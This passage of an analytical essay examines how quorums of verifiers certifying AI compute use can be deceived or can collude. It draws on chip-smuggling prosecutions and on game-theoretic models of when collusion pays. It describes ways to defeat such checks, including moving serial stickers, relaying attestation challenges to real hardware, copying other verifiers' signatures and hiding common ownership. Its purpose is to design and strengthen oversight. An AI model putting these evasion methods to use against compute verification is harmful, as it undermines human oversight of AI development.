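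Five inspectors who had visited the same warehouses and read the same stickers would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion. A serial number on a sticker doesn't reliably identify the hardware, because anyone can loosen the sticker with a hair dryer and move it to another machine. A higher K helps against deception when the members check different evidence, such as electricity use, customs records and the hardware itself.

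A simple functional test would also have been hard to defeat, because the dummies did not work. If, for example, 300 of the 2,107 units had been dummies, an inspector who switched on 20 units at random would have had about a 5% chance of missing every dummy. If all the units had been dummies, testing one would have been enough to find a dummy.

Attestation would add a stronger test. A server with a working chip can sign a random number with a key that doesn't move with its sticker. A replica would lack the key, but it could relay the number to the real server in China to be signed, so the inspector would need a safeguard against relays, as in Data Center Execution Assurance.

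Heavier sanctions on the deceived verifiers would have had limited value. They might have kept the compliance worker at the warehouse in August, but the Commerce officer was apparently there and asking questions. Sanctions on the deceivers are already substantial. Conspiracy to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and the two other conspiracy charges carry up to five years each.

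Gerut reports that Supermicro had earlier paid a much smaller penalty, a total of about $455,000 to three US government departments, over exports to Iran between 2001 and 2003, and that a sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". Because the fines were imposed on the company and prosecutors named none of its founders, they are weak evidence of how an individual would respond to the threat of 20 years in prison.

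#### The state of the case

Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars* reported that Sun and Liaw both pleaded not guilty at first. In October 2026, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts under a deal with prosecutors. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists the counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice.

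A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea does not establish the allegations against Liaw, who still denies the charges, or Chang, who has not appeared in court. The court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

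Supermicro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules. In August it announced that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, though Gerut (2026) wrote that questions remained. Singapore is also investigating. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

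### When an inspector's own colleagues are accused

A case in Taiwan comes closer to collusion among verifiers, because two companies had to approve the sale. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), buyers of Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips have to be on an Nvidia whitelist, and both companies verify their documents. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies also have to inspect the site and verify the intended use. The procedure works like a 2-of-2 quorum, although the companies did not design it as one.

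In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted eight people for breach of trust and forgery. They include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch. A Taiwanese company, Flying Tiger, wanted 130 servers, supposedly for a Chief Telecom data centre. Prosecutors allege that the defendants knew the site lacked the electricity and bandwidth for the servers, concealed this, and had the Nvidia manager tell his company that the required verification was complete and ask it to approve the order.

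UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, a report on a later hearing, adds that both companies had sent people to the site in September 2025. Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager knew that Flying Tiger was passing off a price quotation as a lease and let Nvidia's reviewers believe that the site met the rules. A Chief Telecom project manager, also a defendant, denied the charges and compared his company's role to a landlord's.

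Whether this was collusion depends partly on whether the members are the companies or the individuals who vouched for the site. If they are the companies, an Nvidia employee deceived Nvidia, which fits the charge of breach of trust. If they are the individuals, staff on both sides may have certified something they knew to be false.

The third test, an understanding between them, is harder to settle. Prosecutors allege that one of the Supermicro managers knew of an illegal sale and agreed with the other to share the proceeds, but both work for the same company. UDN's list of people accused of jointly planning the resale includes one of the Supermicro managers but not the Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors accuse of concealment and of hurrying the approval.

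A quorum of companies is therefore easier to corrupt than it appears if each company relies on one employee's word. If the quorum is two, an outsider needs to persuade only two managers rather than two boards of directors. The managers may gain from selling their word, while their employers bear most of the damage.

A third check, which relied on different evidence, eventually stopped part of the scheme. According to UDN, when the last 56 servers were due to go to Japan, customs demanded an export permit from another government agency, and the false papers submitted for it exposed the scheme. The authorities seized the 56 servers, but by then 74 others had been resold.

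### Verifiers who sign without checking

A verifier can also sign a false statement without checking it, because checking takes a lot of work and someone else has already signed. It may know that this breaks its duty, but it has not colluded, because it has no understanding with anyone and may not know that the statement is false.

Copying can undo the protection that a quorum gives against honest error. For example, in a 3-of-5 quorum, members B and C might wait for A's answer and repeat it, while D and E check for themselves. Suppose each real check has a 5% chance of passing a false claim. If A accepts the false claim, B and C do too, and the quorum has its three signatures. If A rejects it, D and E can supply only two. The false claim therefore passes 5% of the time, the same as with one verifier.

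Under a 4-of-5 rule, A and at least one of D and E have to err, which happens about 0.5% of the time. That is an improvement but still about 160 times the rate for five independent checks. A higher K may also make copying more common if each member assumes the others are checking carefully.

Sanctions work better here than against most of the other causes, because an idle verifier can reform without anyone's cooperation. Suppose that a site visit costs c, that a member who skips it has a chance q of exposure, and that the sanction is F. A member who cares only about money makes the visit if

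c < q × F.

If a visit costs a verifier $20,000 and skipping it carries a 5% chance of exposure, the sanction has to exceed $400,000 to make skipping unprofitable. Raising the chance of exposure to 50%, for instance by sometimes submitting a claim known to be false, would lower that threshold to $40,000. Rewards for real checks can also make skipping them unprofitable.

Bittensor, a network that pays participants for AI work, has had problems with validators copying each other's scores. Validators earn rewards when their scores for the work agree with the consensus, so one that can read the others' scores can earn money by copying them. The network introduced a procedure in which validators commit to hidden scores and reveal them later, which makes fresh scores harder to copy. Copying old scores still earns rewards if the right answers change slowly. In compute verification they often would,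 since a machine that was in a given building last month is probably still there.

Copied signatures also help a coalition. If B and C always sign whatever A signs, an outsider who wants to corrupt the 3-of-5 quorum needs to bribe only A. B and C would contribute to the false certificate without being paid or knowing about the bribe.

### One owner behind several seats

If one company controls three of the five seats, the 3-of-5 rule gives no protection against that company. It doesn't need to persuade anyone, keep a bargain secret or share the gains. A 4-of-5 rule would force it to find one outside partner, but only a designer who knew about the common ownership would see the need for a fourth signature. The useful measure is the smallest number of separate owners who together hold enough seats to meet the threshold.

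Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured something similar for a network already in operation. Bittensor consists of subnets, each devoted to a kind of AI work. A validator's influence within a subnet depends on its stake, the amount of the network's currency committed to it. Using public blockchain records from the 64 subnets then active, they calculated the smallest coalition that would hold 51% of a subnet's stake. They ranked the holders by stake and added up their stakes from the largest down until the total reached 51%.

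They found that both stake and rewards were heavily concentrated, and that rewards depended much more on stake than on the quality of the work. They also tested capping every stake at the 88th percentile. The cap raised the median size of the coalition needed for control in daily, weekly and monthly data.

Suppose that ten wallets hold stakes of 30, 25, 15, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The two largest hold 55% of the total, so the smallest controlling coalition is two wallets. If the network counts no more than 15 from any wallet, the total falls to 75 and the smallest controlling coalition rises to three.

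However, the owner of the 30% wallet can split it into two wallets of 15%, and the owner of the 25% wallet can split it into 15% and 10%. The two owners then have 55% again without any wallet exceeding the cap, but the measure would give a coalition of four. Blockchain records identify wallets rather than people, so fewer owners may be in control than the measure indicates, and a cap gives large holders a reason to conceal their holdings by splitting them among more wallets.

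Bittensor's validators score AI work and do not attest to hardware, and anyone can open a wallet, so applying the result to compute verifiers is an inference. A treaty body or regulator could admit a short list of named organisations, which are much harder to create in large numbers than wallets, but it would still have to find out who controls them.

Shareholdings alone may not show whether companies are under common control. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) describes Supermicro's links with two Taiwanese suppliers, Ablecom and Compuware, each run by a brother of Supermicro's chief executive. The chief executive and his wife together own only about 10.5% of Ablecom, yet Supermicro paid the two suppliers about $983 million over three fiscal years. The indictment names neither supplier, and these links do not show that one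 person directs all three companies. But if such companies applied for separate seats in a quorum, a rule based only on majority shareholdings would treat them as independent.

When one owner controls several verifiers, penalizing each verifier separately doesn't make them restrain one another. The owner compares the total penalty with what it would gain from a false attestation. It doesn't have to worry that one of its verifiers will refuse, although an employee might still report the scheme.

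### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a government orders two companies with different shareholders to certify a false claim about a military data centre, and both knowingly do so. If refusing would mean prison or closure, neither company has a real choice, and the case is closer to common control than to collusion. The case is closer to collusion under pressure if refusing would mean losing a contract, because each company could still have refused. The difference is one of degree, and outsiders may never see the order.

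It may be better to treat design and punishment separately. A designer who sets K should count the two companies as one verifier if the same government can plausibly compel both, even if it never has. A court that later punishes them should consider how much freedom each had. Heavier sanctions on the companies would help only if they outweighed the government's threats or offers, and a government determined to cheat could compensate both companies for any fine.

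Silence is also difficult to classify, because it may not involve any understanding between the verifiers. Three verifiers might each suspect that a data centre is hiding a forbidden training run, but sign without investigating further or telling the others, only because each wants to keep a valuable client. Competition authorities face a similar difficulty with companies that raise their prices together without discussing it.

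The second and third tests help to separate the possibilities. A verifier that suspects a problem and avoids looking has broken its duty on its own. If each verifier signs because it counts on the others to keep quiet, they have an unspoken understanding that comes close to collusion. There will usually be no direct evidence of this. But sometimes an outsider arranges the silence. US prosecutors charged a Canadian executive, Benlin Yuan, with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. If such inspectors accepted the instruction and each knew that the others had too, their silence would be part of an agreement.

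A verifier with doubts can also withdraw. In October 2024, the accounting firm EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor in the middle of an audit, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it. The dispute was about the company's accounts, not its exports. Supermicro hired a replacement, BDO, within weeks. A special committee of the board later found no evidence of misconduct and rejected EY's reasons for resigning. BDO is not accused of wrongdoing in the smuggling case.

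A public resignation at least warns those who rely on the signatures. If a compute verifier left quietly and the prover could choose its successor, the quorum would still have n members and the same K, but it would have lost a member who might have refused to collude.

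## When colluding pays: the expected-sanction model

Some verifiers would refuse to collude whatever they were offered, but a designer cannot tell in advance which ones. A cautious designer therefore assumes that every member of a quorum will certify something false if it expects to gain by it. This expectation depends on the reward for colluding, the chance of exposure, and how much the verifier would lose if exposed.

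Economists have studied this calculation for single offenders since the 1960s. The most detailed version for groups that guard secure hardware dates from 2025 and concerns blockchain services running on cloud computers. Any application to verifiers of AI compute in this section is an inference.

### One offender

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

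If an offence brings in Y, the probability of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, the expected utility is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U converts money into utility. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money (a risk-neutral person), this reduces to Y − p × f. The offence pays if Y is greater than p × f.

Suppose a prover offers a lone verifier $1 million to sign a false attestation. If the verifier has a 10% chance of being exposed and would then lose $20 million, its expected loss is $2 million, so it should refuse. If the chance of being exposed is only 4%, the expected loss is $800,000 and signing is profitable.

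A 5% chance of losing $40 million is the same average loss as a 10% chance of losing $20 million. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment, while people who like risk respond more to a higher probability of being punished. He cites two analyses of US state data on seven felonies, in which the probability of punishment usually had a larger effect than its severity. Large companies may weigh risks differently from people who commit robberies and burglaries.

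Catching offenders costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money between parties. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them very heavily. But a verifier cannot lose more than it has. If the verifier in the example is worth only $5 million, a $20 million penalty deters it no more than a $5 million one. At a 10% chance of exposure, its expected loss is $500,000, so it accepts the bribe. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 20% to deter it.

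### What a threshold adds

In a 3-of-5 quorum, a verifier that wants to certify something false has to find two partners. If it fails, it gains nothing and may still be exposed. If it succeeds, it has to share the gains, and either partner might make a mistake or confess.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers such a threshold for protecting a valuable invention. The parties use a k-of-n split, with each share in a TEE from a different provider. The arrangement is secure if the colluders' expected gain does not exceed their penalty, which limits the value of the inventions it can protect. The paper considers only coalitions of exactly k, because extra members would not increase the total gain.

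*TEEBFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou of Subzero Labs, 2025) gives a fuller model. It covers cloud providers that jointly guard a secret under Data Center Execution Assurance, the scheme that combines a chipmaker's report with one from the data-centre owner. The model assumes that a provider with physical access to a TEE can extract whatever is inside it, so the secret is safe only if the providers who want to steal it are too few to succeed.

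### The payoff from joining

Shamis and colleagues set K at a simple majority of the n providers, so K is 3 when n is 5. A successful coalition splits a prize ω equally among its members. A member loses F if the authorities punish it. F can vary between members in the model, but the calculations here use the same F for all.

Each coalition member has a probability q of exposure, independent of the others. The coalition stays hidden only if every member does, so the probability that at least one of K members is exposed is

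p_K = 1 − (1 − q)^K.

If q is 5.27%, for example, three members all stay hidden with probability 0.9473³, or 85%, and p_K is 15%.

In the model, if one member is exposed, the coalition loses the prize and every member incurs F. This assumes that investigators who discover one colluder can also prove who the others were.

Suppose a member is certain that its K−1 partners will join. Its expected gain is

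(1 − p_K) × ω/K − p_K × F.

The first term is its share of the prize, multiplied by the chance of getting away with it. The second is the expected punishment. Colluding pays, or at least breaks even, if

ω(1 − p_K)/K ≥ p_K × F,

which can be rearranged as

ω ≥ K × [p_K/(1 − p_K)] × F.

Shamis and colleagues use K = 3, p_K = 15% and F = $135 billion as their baseline. The break-even prize is 3 × (0.15/0.85) × $135 billion, or about $71.5 billion, which gives each member about $23.8 billion. An 85% chance of receiving that share is worth $20.25 billion, which offsets a 15% chance of losing $135 billion.

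#### Keeping or losing the prize

In Becker's formula, a convicted offender keeps the income from the offence, minus the punishment. In the quorum model, exposed colluders get no prize. If they kept the prize, the break-even prize would fall to 3 × 0.15 × $135 billion, or $60.75 billion.

For AI compute, the lower figure may sometimes be more realistic. A provider that loses its licence after copying a rival's confidential model may still have the copy, and revoking a false certificate does not undo a finished training run.

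Losing the prize when exposed also means that raising the chance of exposure deters colluders more than raising the punishment by the same proportion, even if they are risk-neutral. Doubling F raises the break-even prize from $71.5 billion to $143 billion. Doubling p_K to 30% raises it to about $174 billion, because this both increases the expected punishment and reduces the expected prize.

#### How much a higher K helps

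The table shows the break-even prize for different values of K when F is $135 billion. The third column holds each member's chance of exposure at 5.27%, so a larger coalition is more likely to be exposed. The last column holds the whole coalition's chance at 15%.

| K | p_K if q is 5.27% | Break-even prize if q is 5.27% | Break-even prize if p_K is always 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | $7.5 billion | $23.8 billion |
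| 2 | 10.3% | $30.9 billion | $47.6 billion |
| 3 | 15.0% | $71.5 billion | $71.5 billion |
| 4 | 19.5% | $131 billion | $95.3 billion |
| 5 | 23.7% | $210 billion | $119 billion |

Shamis and colleagues hold p_K fixed when they vary K in their calibration, as in the last column, so a higher K helps only by dividing the prize among more members. If each recruit adds a separate risk of exposure, as their formula for p_K implies, a higher K also makes exposure more likely, and the third column applies. The last column is closer to the truth if exposure depends mainly on a single event, such as an inspector noticing that a registered machine is missing, which would reveal a coalition of five no sooner than a coalition of three.

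### Why refusing can also be stable

A member deciding whether to join may not be certain of its partners. In the model, α is the probability it assigns to each other provider joining, and π is the resulting probability that at least K−1 of them do. Looking for partners is risky too, since it means approaching people who might report the plan. Shamis and colleagues assume that an attempt exposes K−1 members to detection even if it fails. The probability of detection at this stage, written p̃, is 1 − (1 − q)^(K−1), or 10.3% in the baseline. The expected gain from joining becomes

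π × (1 − p_K) × ω/K − [p̃ + π × (p_K − p̃)] × F.

If a member expects nobody else to join, π is zero and only −p̃ × F remains, a loss of $13.9 billion whatever the size of the prize. Each member therefore does best to refuse if they expect the others to refuse. This makes refusal by all members an equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by changing only their own choice.

(It may seem harsh to charge a lone conspirator with the exposure of two people. If it risked only its own 5.27%, it would still lose $7.1 billion on average, and refusing would remain an equilibrium.)

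If a member is certain that the others will join, π is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Joining is then also an equilibrium if the prize is at least $71.5 billion. Above that figure, the outcome depends on what members expect of each other. With a prize of $100 billion, for instance, joining pays if the chance of finding enough partners is above 63%. In a quorum of five, that requires each of the other four to be more than about 46% likely to join.

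Shamis and colleagues call the collusive equilibrium "all-join", although their formula divides the prize among K members rather than n. The name fits the formula if joining means being willing to take part and only three willing members are needed. If all five actually took part, shared the prize and each ran a separate risk of exposure, the break-even prize would be $210 billion (last row of the table).

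### From the prize to $1.19 trillion

The best-known figure in the model is the value that a quorum could protect, which is much larger than the prize. Shamis and colleagues reason that colluders can rarely take everything at once. Someone who secretly learned of upcoming trades on a stock market could profit from each trade, but would need to keep that access for a long time to capture the value of the whole market. They write the prize as

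ω = β × V,

where V is the total value that the system secures and β is the fraction that colluders can extract before someone stops them. With β at 6%, a prize of $71.5 billion corresponds to a total of $71.5 billion / 0.06, or about $1.19 trillion.

#### Where the inputs come from

The $135 billion sanction is 7.5% of $1.8 trillion, the assumed market value of a very large cloud company. The percentage comes from evidence that listed companies' shares fall 7% to 8% on average after a security breach. Shamis and colleagues also mention fines, lost customers and repair costs, but the baseline sanction includes only the fall in share value. They point out that most of the breaches in that evidence were innocent, and that the market would probably punish deliberate theft more severely. Criminal penalties for the people involved would add to the sanction.

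The 15% detection probability comes from an estimate that price-fixing cartels have a 13% to 17% chance of being detected each year. That estimate may not apply to hardware or to a theft that lasts only weeks.

The 6% value for β is based on stock-market turnover. In large markets, shares worth 60% to 80% of total market value change hands each year, or roughly 5% to 7% a month. The 6% is cautious if colluders go undetected for as long as intruders in computer systems typically do, which is about ten days, because only about 2% would change hands in that time. Other traders may also become suspicious and trade less, which would reduce what colluders can take.

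The next table applies the formula to the ranges that Shamis and colleagues consider, changing one input at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Value secured across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction F | $135 billion | $100–135 billion | $0.88–1.19 trillion |
| Detection probability p_K | 15% | 5–20% | $0.36–1.69 trillion |
| Extractable fraction β | 6% | 10–3% | $0.71–2.38 trillion |
| Threshold K | 3 | 3–7 | $1.19–2.78 trillion |

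Changing one input at a time overstates how secure the result is if several inputs are wrong together. With every input at its least favourable value, the protected total falls to about $158 billion, less than a seventh of the baseline, and the break-even prize is about $15.8 billion.

#### Applying the calibration to AI compute

The baseline requires verifiers that each stand to lose $135 billion. A few cloud companies might have that much at stake, but a quorum of specialist auditors or small registry operators would not. If three colluders could each lose $20 million and the chance of detection is 15%, the same formula gives a break-even prize of only $10.6 million, which many provers could afford to offer.

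The step from prize to total value is also less reliable for AI. The figure for β relies on a market where value becomes available gradually. If a coalition rebuilds a key that protects an AI model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), it may be able to copy the whole model at once. In that case β is close to 1, and the baseline quorum protects a model worth about $71.5 billion, not $1.19 trillion.

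A long training run requires a continuing series of false certificates, because the prover needs the deception to last until the run is complete. If verifiers renew their statements every week, a 100-day run requires about 15 false ones, and exposure halfway through could stop the prover from finishing the model. But a half-trained model may have some value, and the colluding verifiers may have received their money at the start.

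A state may also value a forbidden military system for reasons that have little to do with money. The formula still applies in principle if someone can put a price on the advantage. But there is no data like stock-market turnover to estimate that price from, so a calculation for a treaty would be much more speculative than one for a blockchain.

### Which outcome members would reach

Above $71.5 billion, both refusal and collusion are equilibria in the baseline. To predict which one members would reach, Shamis and colleagues use global games, a branch of game theory in which each player has a slightly different estimate of the same uncertain fact, such as the size of the prize. They claim that as these estimates converge, members collude whenever collusion is an equilibrium. If so, members would switch from refusing to colluding at $71.5 billion.

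In the standard result, by contrast, players choose the "risk-dominant" equilibrium when the differences in their information almost disappear. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed this in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* for games with two players who each choose between two actions. The risk-dominant equilibrium takes into account how much each player loses if the other does something unexpected, so it can differ from the equilibrium with the highest payoffs.

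*Global Games*, a survey by Morris and Shin (2000), illustrates the difference with an example in which two people decide whether to invest. Someone who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, while someone who stays out gets nothing. If both know θ, investing together is an equilibrium whenever θ is at least zero. But if each has only a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they invest only when their estimate is above one half. A person with an estimate just above zero would gain almost nothing by investing if the other invested, and would lose almost 1 if the other did not.

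#### The three-fifths rule

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, provide the extension needed for a quorum of five. A stag hunt is a game in which each player can take a safe reward alone or join a risky venture that does better as more players join. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, also credit them with extending the result from two players to any finite number.

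Suppose each of the five verifiers joins if its estimate of the prize is above a certain cutoff. For a verifier whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff, the others who join are those with higher estimates. It cannot infer its rank from its own estimate, so it is equally likely to have the highest estimate, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. There is therefore a one-in-five chance each that zero, one, two, three or four others will join.

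More accurate estimates do not help, because they bring all five closer together without telling the member where it ranks. A 3-of-5 coalition needs two partners, and it has them in three of the five cases. More generally, the member at the cutoff has a chance of success of

(n − K + 1)/n.

In the baseline, the two cases with too few partners each cost it $13.9 billion. The other three each give it 0.85 × ω/3 minus an expected punishment of $20.25 billion. The cutoff is where these average to zero:

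3 × (0.85 × ω/3 − $20.25 billion) = 2 × $13.86 billion.

This gives ω ≈ $104 billion, about 46% higher than the $71.5 billion that Shamis and colleagues expect. They mistakenly treat success as certain at the cutoff, but a member at the cutoff has no reason to expect that all the others have higher estimates. Their own equation for the cutoff, which averages over the number of others who join, also gives three-fifths.

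The error does not affect their $1.19 trillion figure, which they calculate for a coalition certain of success, as a deliberately cautious bound. With a break-even prize of $104 billion, the corresponding total would be about $1.73 trillion.

The number of members now matters even if K stays the same. The table uses the baseline figures with K = 3.

| Rule | Chance that the member at the cutoff finds enough partners | Break-even prize, partners certain | Break-even prize, partners uncertain |
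|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1/3 | $71.5 billion | $169 billion |
| 3-of-5 | 3/5 | $71.5 billion | $104 billion |
| 3-of-7 | 5/7 | $71.5 billion | $91 billion |

A larger group gives a would-be colluder more possible partners. So if a designer adds members to improve liveness but leaves K unchanged, doubt about the other members becomes a weaker deterrent.

#### How far the result holds

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) proves that a single outcome also survives in games with many players and many actions, but finds that the outcome may depend on the exact pattern of errors in the players' estimates. This doesn't affect the $104 billion figure, because the pattern never matters when identical players choose between two actions, as a table reproduced in Oyama's lecture notes *Global Games* (2024) shows. The pattern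 can matter when players differ, so the result may be less reliable if sanctions are unequal.

A more serious limitation is that the argument rules out collusion below $104 billion but doesn't prove that members collude above it. The argument starts with a prize of just under $71.5 billion, where joining loses money even if everyone else joins. A member who estimates the prize at slightly above that figure knows that others may have estimates below it and will refuse, so it refuses too. A member with a slightly higher estimate has to allow for that refusal, so it also refuses, and the same reasoning continues up to $104 billion.

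To predict collusion above $104 billion, the reasoning also has to start from a prize so large that a member would join whatever the others did, and then work downwards. No such prize exists in this model, because a member who joins alone always loses $13.9 billion. Everyone refusing therefore remains an equilibrium at any prize, contrary to Shamis and colleagues' claim that collusion becomes practically certain above the boundary.

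van Damme and Carlsson avoid this problem because their safe reward can become so poor that joining is better in every case. De Sinopoli and colleagues avoid it by including some participants who always take the risky action. A quorum could have similar members. If a government threatens to close any verifier that refuses, for example, refusing may cost more than a failed attempt to collude. If members think that the others might be under such pressure, they have more reason to expect them to join.

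The type of uncertainty also matters. The $104 billion figure applies when members are unsure about a shared fact, such as the size of the prize. van Damme and Carlsson also examine a game in which each player may have a private reason to drop out, unrelated to anyone else's. In that game, cooperation and refusal can both remain equilibria. Suppose each of the two partners in a planned coalition of three has an independent 1% chance of backing out because an employee objects. Both partners then join 98% of the time, and the break-even prize rises only from $71.5 billion to about $72.5 billion.

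Experiments give another reason not to rely on the higher figure. *Cooperation against all predictions* (Bolle and Spiller, 2021) tested four versions of a four-player stag hunt in which three leading theories of equilibrium selection predicted no cooperation. Between 70.3% and 99.7% of choices were cooperative. The players did not risk punishment for an illegal act, so verifiers may be more hesitant. But if members of a quorum were similarly optimistic that the others would join in, collusion could begin well below $104 billion.

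### When members can talk first

The extra $33 billion of protection comes entirely from doubt about what the others will do. Members who can talk may remove that doubt. If they compare estimates and agree that the prize is $90 billion, they know that collusion pays as long as enough of them join, and they can settle on joining. The break-even prize then falls back to $71.5 billion.

Members can coordinate by talking only if they believe each other. Morris and Shin examine this by adding to their investment example a small payment δ that each person receives if the other invests. If δ is zero or negative, neither gains by misleading the other, so they can share their estimates honestly and reach the best joint outcome. If δ is positive, each wants the other to invest even when planning not to invest, so their statements lose credibility, although some communication may still help.

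In a quorum, δ would be positive if a verifier benefited when its colleagues colluded without it. The verifier might win their customers after a scandal, or collect a reward for reporting them. A member who says "I will sign if you do" could then be trying to get the others to collude without it. If collusion by others instead damaged the whole quorum's reputation, both an honest refusal and an offer to join would be more believable.

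Even a sincere promise may not be enough to get a coalition to act. Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether a reader would accept a bet that pays $10,000 if another person accepts a similar one, but costs $90,000 if that person declines. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person. A coalition can reduce this risk by committing its members before anyone acts. Each could put down a deposit that it loses if it backs out, or three holders of a split key could exchange their shares simultaneously. An outside briber who pays members even if the attempt fails would also reduce their risk.

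Collusion as defined earlier requires an understanding between the members, so most coalitions will already have overcome at least some of this doubt. A designer should therefore use $71.5 billion as the limit in the baseline and treat any protection from mutual suspicion as a bonus.

The limit may be lower still for members who have already talked without anyone noticing. In the model, two-thirds of the coalition's 15% exposure comes from the search for partners. Once that stage has passed safely, the remaining chance of exposure is only 5.27%, and going ahead pays if

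(1 − q) × ω/K ≥ q × F.

With the baseline figures, this requires a prize of only about $22.5 billion. A coalition that weighs the whole plan from the beginning would still need $71.5 billion to justify it. But compute verifiers would often have legitimate reasons to meet, such as inspecting a site or agreeing on technical standards. If they can discuss collusion at those meetings with little extra risk, a prize much closer to $22.5 billion may be enough for them to start colluding.

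## Whether individual sanctions deter a coalition

In Shamis and colleagues' baseline calibration, colluding in a 3-of-5 quorum becomes profitable once the prize reaches about $71.5 billion. This break-even prize depends on their assumptions that exposing one colluder leads to the punishment of all, that each has $135 billion to lose, and that they share the prize equally. If investigators can punish only the colluders they expose, the break-even prize falls by about two-thirds. It falls by a similar amount if members face unequal sanctions and the coalition recruits those with the least to lose.

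The calculations below keep the other baseline figures: five members, a threshold of three, a 15% chance that the coalition is exposed, and an extractable fraction (β) of 6%. The model concerns blockchain services, so any application of it to AI compute is an inference.

### Joint and individual liability

Under joint liability, each of the three colluders has a 15% chance of paying and an expected loss of $20.25 billion. Under individual liability, a member pays only if investigators expose that member, so its chance of paying falls to 5.27% and its expected loss to about $7.1 billion.

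Suppose that exposing any member still costs the whole coalition its prize. Colluding then breaks even when

(1 − p_K) × ω/K = q × F.

With the baseline figures, the break-even prize is 3 × 0.0527 × $135 billion / 0.85, or about $25.1 billion. The total value the quorum protects falls from $1.19 trillion to about $419 billion.

Individual liability also removes much of the benefit of a higher K. If each member's chance of exposure stays at 5.27%, raising K from three to five increases the break-even prize from $71.5 billion to $210 billion under joint liability, but only from $25.1 billion to $46.7 billion under individual liability. This is because one member's mistake gets every member punished under joint liability, while under individual liability the others lose only their shares of the prize.

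Most real cases would probably fall between the two. Let r be the chance that investigators who have exposed one colluder can also prove the part that another played. A member then pays with probability

q + r × (p_K − q).

If r is 50%, this comes to about 10.1%, and the break-even prize is $48.3 billion. Conspiracy charges like those in the Supermicro case can cover everyone involved, but prosecutors have to prove that each defendant took part.

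### The members with least to lose

If a coalition needs three of five members and will split the prize equally, it makes sense to recruit the three who face the smallest sanctions. Replacing a member with one who has less to lose leaves everyone's share unchanged, and the new member is easier to persuade than the old one. Shamis and colleagues use this argument to show that if any coalition of K members can profit, the K members with the smallest sanctions can too.

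The hardest member of that coalition to persuade is the binding member, the one with the most to lose. If it refused, the plan would stop, because any replacement would have even more to lose. The binding sanction is therefore the Kth smallest in the quorum. In a 3-of-5 quorum, it is the middle one, and the two largest sanctions have no effect on whether collusion is worthwhile.

Shamis and colleagues suggest that sanctions might follow Zipf's law, a pattern that economists have found in the sizes of firms. The second-largest member has half as much to lose as the largest, the third has a third as much, and so on. If the largest sanction is $135 billion, the five are

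$135 billion, $67.5 billion, $45 billion, $33.75 billion and $27 billion.

The three members of the cheapest coalition have $27 billion, $33.75 billion and $45 billion to lose, so the binding sanction is $45 billion. The break-even prize is 3 × (0.15/0.85) × $45 billion, or $23.8 billion, and the protected value is about $397 billion.

The $1.19 trillion figure is three times as high because Shamis and colleagues replaced the binding sanction with $135 billion, their estimate for a very large cloud company. For both that figure and Zipf's law to hold, the third-largest provider would have to be worth $1.8 trillion and the largest $5.4 trillion. A quorum could also reach $1.19 trillion if at least three of its five members each had $135 billion to lose, but very few companies are that large.

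#### Why adding members may not help

Under Zipf's law, a larger quorum includes smaller firms. Under majority rule with an odd number of members, K is (n + 1)/2, and the Kth smallest sanction is also the Kth largest. If C is the largest sanction, the binding sanction is C/K. Multiplying it by K gives

K × C/K = C.

The binding sanction shrinks in the same proportion as the number of members who must share the prize grows. A larger majority quorum therefore gives more protection only if each additional colluder makes exposure more likely. The table shows the results if this is true and if it is not, with C at $135 billion.

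| Rule | Binding sanction | K × binding sanction | Break-even prize if p_K is always 15% | Break-even prize if q is always 5.27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | $67.5 billion | $135 billion | $23.8 billion | $15.4 billion |
| 3-of-5 | $45 billion | $135 billion | $23.8 billion | $23.8 billion |
| 4-of-7 | $33.75 billion | $135 billion | $23.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| 5-of-9 | $27 billion | $135 billion | $23.8 billion | $42.0 billion |

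A designer would need an 8-of-15 rule to get back to the original $71.5 billion by enlarging the quorum, assuming every colluder adds an independent risk of exposure. If exposure usually comes from a single event, no number of extra members would be enough.

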